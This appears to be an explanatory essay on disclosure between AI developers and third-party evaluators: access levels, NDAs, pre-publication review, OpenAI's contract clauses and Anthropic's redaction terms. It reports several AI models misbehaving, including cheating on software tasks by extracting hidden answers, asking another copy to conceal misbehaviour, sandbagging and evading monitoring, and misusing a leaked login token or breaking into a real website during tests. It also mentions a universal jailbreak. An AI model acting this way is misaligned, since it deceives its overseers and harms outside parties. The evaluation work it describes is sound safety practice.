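# What AI Evaluators and Model Developers Must Disclose to Each Other

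## What each side knows and the other does not

Third-party evaluators test AI models built by other organisations. The company that trained a model is its developer, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures how much AI agents can do on their own and assesses whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The British and American governments run their own evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known since 2026 as CAISSI).

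Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the public can use the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, outsiders can check the developer's own tests, study the same question by other methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biological weapons. In each case, each side has information the other lacks, the evaluator about the test and the developer about the model. Most of the exchange between them is voluntary. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that this leaves evaluators with little bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to work with them.

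### One evaluation, from first contact to publication

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026, is a good example because METR published a list of what it received and under what conditions.

Evaluations usually start in secret. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's routine. Researchers give an unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people working on that evaluation may prompt the model, read its replies, or know which developer sent it and when the testing will happen. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out from a few honest denials which model they do have.

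Contracts can also restrict what evaluators disclose. METR (2026) tested Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars the recipient of confidential information from passing it on. Such agreements can cover a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses that treat the outputs of any unreleased model, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract itself as confidential. Under that wording, an evaluator that finds a flaw in an unreleased model needs permission to mention it.

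OpenAI gave METR access to Sol through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies. METR got the final checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. Outsiders often test an earlier checkpoint, and those results may not hold for the released model. METR also got a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the unsummarised reasoning the model writes before it answers.

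Developers can also give evaluators a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI lent one to a panel of biology experts, who ran their own scenarios on it and scored how much its answers would help a novice. If the model had refused their questions, the experts would have learned little about its knowledge.

All this is still mostly black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access shows all of them. A tester could then, for example, watch which internal signals change when the model gives a false answer.

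OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The choice of harness can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, includes choosing a good harness and setting the token budget (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range.

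METR could get some of the information it needed only by asking OpenAI. OpenAI updated its replies to a METR questionnaire and described incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR had also relied on OpenAI's statements in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. OpenAI told METR that no important elicitation technique had been missed and that there was no reason to think the model especially prone to hiding its abilities. These statements are developer assurances, which the evaluator relies on but usually cannot check.

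METR ran Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. As a result, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheated runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

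So the evaluator's choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It based its conclusion, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the company being evaluated, had supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before METR could publish it. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check for confidential material and leave judgements about risk alone, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions or tone as a result. But the contract gave OpenAI a right of approval, so OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this to readers and told them not to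 treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

The report came out on June 26, 2026. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document describing the model and the safety tests behind its release. The card covers test results at length and in detail, but it describes the training data only briefly, as coming from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Nobody could tell from that description whether a given test question was in the training set.

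The developer also sets the schedule. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. An evaluator that learns the release date late has to choose tests that fit the time left.

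### Who holds what

| The evaluator holds | The developer holds |
|---|---|
| Test items, including those it has never published | Checkpoints, and whether users will get the version under test |
| Answers to those items | Training methods and data, and so whether the answers were in them |
| Scoring rules, such as how to count a cheated task | Safeguards, how they work, and versions of the model without them |
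| The harness it built for the test | Raw chains of thought |
| Transcripts of each run (the developer may have a copy if the runs pass through its API) | Results of its own internal tests |
| Findings, including those that never reach the report | Known incidents of misbehaviour inside the company |
| Its funding and conflicts of interest | Release plans |

The bottom left entry is easy to overlook, but readers need it to judge everything above it. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses many free tokens that they provide. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits that were called "external" even though the developer had picked the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and sometimes kept the right to veto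 unfavorable findings.

Evaluators sometimes work without any of the information in the right-hand column. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Three are labeled "No company involvement", all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The other 12 were partnerships.

### Why the problem runs both ways

A developer that sees the test can fit the model to it, even unintentionally. Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants end up in the training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. The score then overstates what the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues recall the stir over GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. That ability looks less remarkable given how many TikZ animals were on the internet for the model to learn from.

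The usual defence is a held-out test set, which the evaluator keeps from the developer. Keeping it secret is difficult because a model has to read the questions to answer them, and it normally does so on computers the developer runs. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. Worries about who had seen the questions were also behind the dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

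A developer that knows how a test is run can game it even without knowing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw an analogy to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was undergoing the official test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. They argue that an AI developer could do this more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. The analogy shows that such gaming is possible, but it is not evidence that any AI developer has done it.

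An evaluator that does not know the model can mismeasure its abilities, most often by underestimating them. This can happen because the harness lacks a feature the model depends on, or because the model refuses the task or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by setting up a situation in which high scores might lead to the model losing abilities or having its release blocked. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs in 52% of its reasoning traces that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. Apollo would have missed those signs if it had seen only the answers. Access to reasoning traces is not a permanent solution, because OpenAI found that the later GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring.

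Evaluators may do better, though, to share some of what they know with developers. In 2023 Anthropic said its staff could have helped ARC, the organisation from which METR later split off, find more worrying behaviour in an audit had they known more about the audit's design. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give the evaluator more access and information and let it rediscover some things for itself, which takes time, than have it give up its independence. This approach works better the longer the testing window is, and an evaluator with only a week may not have time for it.

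Developers, in turn, want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and guarding what it receives. This concern is reasonable, since METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The obvious way to check on an evaluator is to watch it work, but that exposes the test to the developer.

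Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. P_M is the information that the developer (the "model owner") wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the developer. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. Likewise, P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R_M is the information that the developer requires from the evaluator. If these sets also overlap (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual. "Information" here includes assurances, such as a guarantee that nobody is logging the prompts.

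The notation is mainly useful for separating hard cases from easy ones. Training data is in the overlap because it is commercially and legally sensitive but also necessary for detecting contamination. The identity of the model version hardly needs to be there, since an arbitrary serial number would let an evaluator confirm that the tested and released models were the same without revealing anything about how either works.

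### Three audiences

The set notation covers only two actors, but real disclosures can involve more. Information can go to the other party, a government or the public, and the same item may be harmless to share with one and damaging to share with another. A held-out question is safe with a government that can keep secrets, but it loses its value once the developer sees it. Publishing the question has much the same effect, because developers train on public text. Details of a safeguard help an evaluator test it, but publishing them would also help attackers get around it.

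An evaluator can see much more than the public does. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public got a separate version. For another review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no information redacted from the public text had been important to its conclusions. Sometimes the public does not even learn who did the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment,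 notes that Google DeepMind's outside testers often go unnamed.

Governments fall somewhere between developers and outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the tests by CAISI and UK AISI among its examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get. A government may also have information it does not want to share with a company, because a test of whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack can itself contain dangerous knowledge. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to document their methods, the system they tested and their uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

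Much of the disagreement about disclosure is about who gets to see the information. OpenAI showed METR, an outside evaluator, the raw reasoning of an unreleased model and told it about embarrassing incidents, but kept the power to decide how much of this METR could share.

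## The case for disclosure on the developer's terms

If a rival learns how a developer trained its newest model, or an attacker obtains a version without safeguards, the developer cannot undo the leak. Developers therefore want to decide what evaluators see, have them sign NDAs, and read their reports before publication.

Developers have an obvious commercial motive for controlling what is disclosed, but Anthropic also gives a safety reason. It gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason and declined to show the committee the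 full report. Anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast should take this reason seriously, because an account of what speeds up AI research could help every laboratory that reads it. But the information is also worth a lot of money, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off.

Some findings could also help criminals. OpenAI says that UK AISI's experts, while testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that maintained the pattern across turns. The public benefits from knowing that the attack worked, but publishing the harness would mostly help people who wanted to use it.

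Developers can also catch mistakes that an evaluator can't notice, such as a mix-up between two checkpoints. This is a good reason to show developers a draft, but a weaker reason to let them block publication. A week before the planned release of its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent a draft to the four participating companies and made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments, but none of them had the right to approve the text.

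### Why review might lead to more sharing

Developers may also share more if they know they can stop the information from spreading further. For example, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, it tested for itself whether an attacker could retrain the model to give dangerous help with biology or hacking, and asked outsiders to criticise the method. According to METR (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the retraining data and transcripts from a trial run on another model. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overstated performance, and OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version.

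METR was reviewing OpenAI's unfinished work, when its advice could still change the experiment. A company that expected outsiders to quote its drafts would probably show them fewer. In return for this early access, OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's account, and used it to have METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper.

GPT-5 is a less clear case. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on that model too. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, but she also credited improvements in the science of evaluation. In both cases OpenAI gave more access and had a right of review, but neither case shows that it would have refused the access without that right.

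The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that developers give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The amount necessary depends on the assessment. An assessor who repeats the developer's tests may need a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. One who applies their own methods needs more time with the model, and perhaps a version with limited safety training. Either way, assessors should sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can handle sensitive access before they receive it.

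The Forum presents this as emerging practice among its members, who are developers, and says that no settled standards exist. It is therefore good evidence of what developers want. But in a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what is "necessary" for the evaluator, often before the evaluator knows what it will find. The Forum says less about publication, and its list of work still to do includes protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information.

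### Can evaluators keep secrets?

METR has published enough about its security to give a partial answer. Besides using codenames, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people on that project can open. Its policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display or a staff member's forecast on a public prediction market. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

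These precautions did not prevent two incidents in 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher put an app for managing AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work uses so many tokens and partly because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

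The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to unreleased models and so had no sensitive keys to steal. In May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed a database that was meant to hold only non-sensitive material. The database also held some sensitive model outputs by mistake, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything non-public.

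METR calls both incidents near misses, which seems fair. Two incidents at one organisation are too few to estimate how often evaluators leak, but they show why a developer might want to limit what it sends and check the recipient's security first. They don't support giving developers a right to approve reports, since reviewing METR's publications would have prevented neither incident.

The same goes for accidents during tests. OpenAI (2026) reported two that summer. In the first, UK AISI had given models internet access during a hacking exercise and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-5.6 Sol then reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside services. In the second, the security firm Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target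 shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for lowered safeguards and learns of incidents. A developer has good reason to want a say in these matters, but that doesn't require control over what the evaluator publishes.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts, which it called illustrative, from its agreements with outside testers. The first two use "Supplier" for the evaluator and could belong to the same contract. The third uses different defined terms, including "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", and starts partway through a provision, so it probably comes from a different contract. The distinction matters because the first two excerpts and the third treat the same question differently.

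Under the Supplier wording, the evaluator may use its work for research, academic publication, science and education. The evaluator "retains, or OpenAI licenses back" this right, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns what the evaluator produces. Any use must be non-commercial. A nonprofit like METR can easily meet that condition, but a firm that sells testing might wonder whether a report that advertises its skills counts as commercial.

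**Written approval.** The evaluator must also submit its work to OpenAI for review and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI explains in its accompanying article that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted clause doesn't limit the review to those purposes. Nor does the clause set a deadline for OpenAI's reply or list grounds for refusal, although the full contract might.

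A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. This helps evaluators, because confidential results can stop being confidential once the model is released. But the definition also applies separately to each version and snapshot, so an early checkpoint can stay non-public after a later one is released, and a helpful-only version may stay non-public permanently.

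The licence clause treats non-public models, their outputs and any work based on them as confidential. The second excerpt also covers all of the evaluator's work product, whichever model it came from, and anything the evaluator learns on the job about OpenAI's business, technology or research. It excludes information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had or that the evaluator properly received from someone else.

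If the two excerpts do belong together, they are awkward to combine. The evaluator may publish its work product as long as it reveals no confidential information, but all of its work product is confidential. The sensible reading is that OpenAI's written approval lifts both restrictions, so publication would depend almost entirely on that approval.

**The agreement's own terms** are also confidential. If they are read literally, an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval. OpenAI seems to give this permission readily, since METR discloses the right of approval at the top of its reports. But it is odd that the company that imposed a restriction can decide whether readers know about it.

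**The two-year limit** appears only in the Researcher wording. Confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes care to protect. Training methods would usually qualify. A description of a model lying to its users would be harder to defend as a trade secret, but it may no longer be of much use after two years.

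The Researcher wording exempts non-commercial research from the confidentiality rules if either OpenAI has approved it in writing or the information comes from a generally available version of the technology. The Supplier wording has no such exemption. The Researcher excerpt also allows disclosures required by law or a court order, as long as the recipient tries to limit them and lets the other side take part in the proceedings.

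### What an evaluator could publish

The first case is an evaluator that has tested the same version of a model that the public now uses. The Researcher wording lets it publish non-commercial results without asking, but the Supplier wording still requires written approval, even though the model is no longer secret. The evaluator might avoid this requirement by repeating the test through an ordinary customer account, if nothing else in its contract forbids it. Raw chains of thought are harder to classify, because a model can be public while its unsummarised reasoning is not, and it is unclear from the excerpts which of the two counts. In practice the reasoning may stay private. Sato, who works at METR, lists some longer reasoning extracts among the material cut from its GPT-5 report.

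If the evaluator tested a checkpoint that OpenAI never released, the Supplier wording bars it from publishing any results, even a single overall score, without written permission. The later release of a similar model makes no difference. The Researcher wording might free the results after two years, but it is unclear when the two years would start, because they run from the "disclosure" of the information and OpenAI did not disclose the evaluator's own measurements to it. In the same excerpt, the public-version exemption explicitly does not cover results from unreleased versions, so whoever drafted it evidently thought those results needed permission. This weakens the argument that the measurements were never confidential because OpenAI never disclosed them.

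The evaluator can disclose the least when a test is abandoned, for example because OpenAI withdraws access halfway through or drops the model. The partial results stay confidential for the reasons above. The model's existence and the plan to test it probably count as information about OpenAI's research, so the evaluator may be unable to tell the public that a test ever began. It could still publish test questions it had written before the project, but perhaps not those it wrote during the project, which would be work product.

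This last result is hard to justify by trade secrecy alone. A developer could reasonably worry that people would mistake a scheduling problem for a scandal, or that the announcement would reveal an unreleased product. But a short, delayed statement with no model name or results would tell a competitor very little.

### The power to suppress

The main objection to this is that a company able to reject a report because it contains an error can also reject it because it is embarrassing. Outsiders would see no report in either case, and the evaluator might not be free to describe the disagreement.

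OpenAI replies that it tries to enable publication and has allowed it many times, citing reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. These reports show that OpenAI often grants approval, but not how often it has refused, because a refused report would not be among them.

OpenAI promises that no payment, in money or in credits for using its models, depends on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator may still hope for the next contract or early access to the next model. Refusing money only partly solves this problem. METR turns down even donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still depends on those companies for access and free tokens. METR acknowledged in its account of the four-company pilot that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it contested.

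METR defends review on narrower grounds than OpenAI does. It considers it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check that a report does not accidentally reveal any. The informal understanding behind its GPT-5.6 Sol report limited OpenAI's review to such checks. METR also thinks the friction of a formal oversight relationship would make it harder for both sides to learn how to run outside evaluations.

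METR warned that the Sol exercise was not robust oversight, so this defence covers only a voluntary trial. If a government or a customer started to treat the report as proof that a model was safe, the contract would have to limit the review to secrets and errors, because an informal promise about the review's purpose would no longer be enough.

### Redaction instead of approval

Anthropic's more recent terms come closer to that. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information instead and share evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic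 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and worked with company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

In practice, that authority covered any non-public information in METR's text. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that authority and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

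These terms left room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published under the same arrangement, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but wrote that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One published disagreement does not prove that Anthropic would tolerate a more damaging one, but readers of the review at least know that the company removed material and roughly what kind.

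The four-company pilot poses more of a problem for the argument that developers will share only if they can approve the result. All four companies took part without that right, and METR reports that they gave it more direct access to non-public information than it had received in earlier evaluations. However, they kept the right to redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out.

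## The case for deep access and independent publication

A developer that chooses what an evaluator sees also limits which problems the evaluator can find. Even a developer that isn't hiding anything may leave out something important because its own staff haven't noticed the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that outside auditors eventually get access "comparable to trusted internal engineers". Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI.

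Much of the study's argument is about what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what it tested but wrong about the company. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. It might loosen a filter the week after the test. Or it might secure its product but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. An evaluator with only an API key would miss all of this, however good its test questions were.

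The argument for independent publication starts from the developer's conflict of interest. The company wants to release its model soon, and its safety staff may feel pressure to approve it. An outside evaluator is useful partly because it gains nothing from the release. But if the developer can block the evaluator's report, the party with the conflict again decides what the public learns.

The study still recommends limits on what auditors publish. The developer could correct factual errors and put its objections on the record. Its board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a redacted version or a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide. Anthropic's 2026 terms with METR are fairly close to this, except that Anthropic decides on redactions.

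### Three levels of access

"Deep access" can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator and how much time the evaluator has. The paper combines these into three access levels intended to reduce both false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where it overstates one.

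Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with some additions. The evaluator gets several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and a way to turn off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous prompts or replies. The developer also shares the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the hazardous topics that the training data covered, a description of its safeguards and how well they perform, and statements about its internal test results. The evaluator has at least 20 business days. This level of access should prevent some simple false negatives, such as mistaking a refusal for inability. But Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal only obvious problems, and suggest using it for minor updates and low-risk models.

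AL2 adds grey-box tools and might suit a release that is much more capable than the last. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses), which may bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. The evaluator also sees log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. If a model would give a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to observe it. The developer also explains how it ran its own tests and which settings and tools the deployed model uses. The minimum time is still 20 business days.

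AL3 is white-box access, for models whose release depends on the test results. The evaluator can inspect and change the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt), examine the classifiers directly, and read the developer's full internal test reports and transcripts. The developer also describes the makeup of its training data and which employees can use the model and how. All this takes more than 20 business days. The hope is to catch problems that may never show in ordinary outputs, such as sandbagging or backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off).

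Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason for white-box access. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and its chain of thought may not reveal that recognition. Apollo wants evaluators to be able to look for this recognition in the model's internal state and steer that state during a test, as testers did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods that used a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed commercial model. The advantage would probably carry over, since closed models are built in much the same way, but these studies don't show how large it would be. The argument that deeper access would reduce false positives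 is weaker. Charnock and colleagues mainly suggest that evaluators with more time and context could rerun doubtful tests.

They also judge that AL2 is "clearly within reach". Developers have offered many of its parts at various times. For instance, OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning and shown log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government evaluators details of their safeguards. But this doesn't show that any evaluator has had all the parts at once.

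The levels are based on public documents, conversations with experts and an interpretation of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which is the source of the 20 days. Even AL1 is more than many evaluators get, since some have had only a week or two. Developers can't always make up for a short test by providing extra documents and tools, because evaluators need time to read the documents and learn to use the tools.

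### Four levels of assurance

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can trust an auditor's conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors should catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
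| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box testing of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety practice | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
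| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

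An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its proposed uses include checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

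The study recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest. These dates and the descriptions of what each level would catch are expert guesses. A real test would have auditors at different levels look for the same planted problem.

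The two schemes use the same terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as an example of grey-box access. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included access to the raw chain of thought, was therefore black-box by the first definition and partly grey-box by the second.

### What evaluators had received by January 2026

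*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most evaluators had only the access ordinary customers had. Even the deeper pilots it identified went no further than API testing, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, a few internal documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Developers often refused to promise not to train on the test material, and such training could contaminate later tests.

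Evaluators also ran into mundane problems. Low usage limits slowed testing for some, and some found that the model had changed partway through. When their systems were overloaded, providers sometimes switched to a weaker model without telling anyone. An evaluator who didn't notice the switch could easily underestimate the stronger model.

Where published records were lacking, the study drew on its authors' experience. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. They know these problems first-hand, but their organisations would also benefit from the access and audits the study recommends.

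Some evaluators have had deeper access since then. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises are more direct evidence for deep access, since nobody could have tested those systems from a customer account. It is unclear whether the companies' own staff would have found the same flaws.

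### Lessons from older industries

Much of the argument for independence relies on comparisons with other kinds of auditing. Financial auditors examine confidential accounts and publish opinions on them, so evaluators can have deep access and still keep secrets. But the collapse of the energy company Enron shows that access is not enough. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could see the accounts, but Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave it a strong incentive to keep Enron as a client.

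*Frontier AI Auditing* draws a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which it links to excessive self-certification under commercial pressure. It also discusses penetration testing, in which a company hires hackers to attack its systems. Penetration testing is probably the closest comparison to AI evaluation. Testers can find serious flaws that good in-house teams have missed, and still stay on good terms with the client.

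These cases support rules about who pays the evaluator and who controls its conclusions. They help much less in deciding whether an evaluator needs to see a model's activations, or whether it needs 20 days or 60. Developers change AI systems far more often than manufacturers change aircraft, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The study also concedes that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, which is what its two highest levels are supposed to do.

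### METR's terms and the AEF-1 standard

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. It said that third-party evaluators should have "formal arrangements and access commitments", which METR did not yet have. METR has since promised to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. It also wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from AI that developers use internally.

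METR's clearest precedent for independent publication is its pilot with four companies, in which the companies could withhold their own information but had no say over METR's conclusions. METR also wrote a private report for each company.

METR asks for more access after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 it listed what outsiders would need to investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, which they could not do from the model's outputs alone. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public learns the basic facts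 sooner.

Evaluators have also tried to agree on common terms. METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce, Brundage's institute AVERI and three other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and launched it with a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page.

AEF-1 says that payment should not depend on the result, and that evaluators should choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It requires enough access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. It also recommends fine-tuning access if customers can fine-tune the model. Under AEF-1, evaluators should also report who they are,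 what they tested, how their access was limited and what restrictions they faced on publishing.

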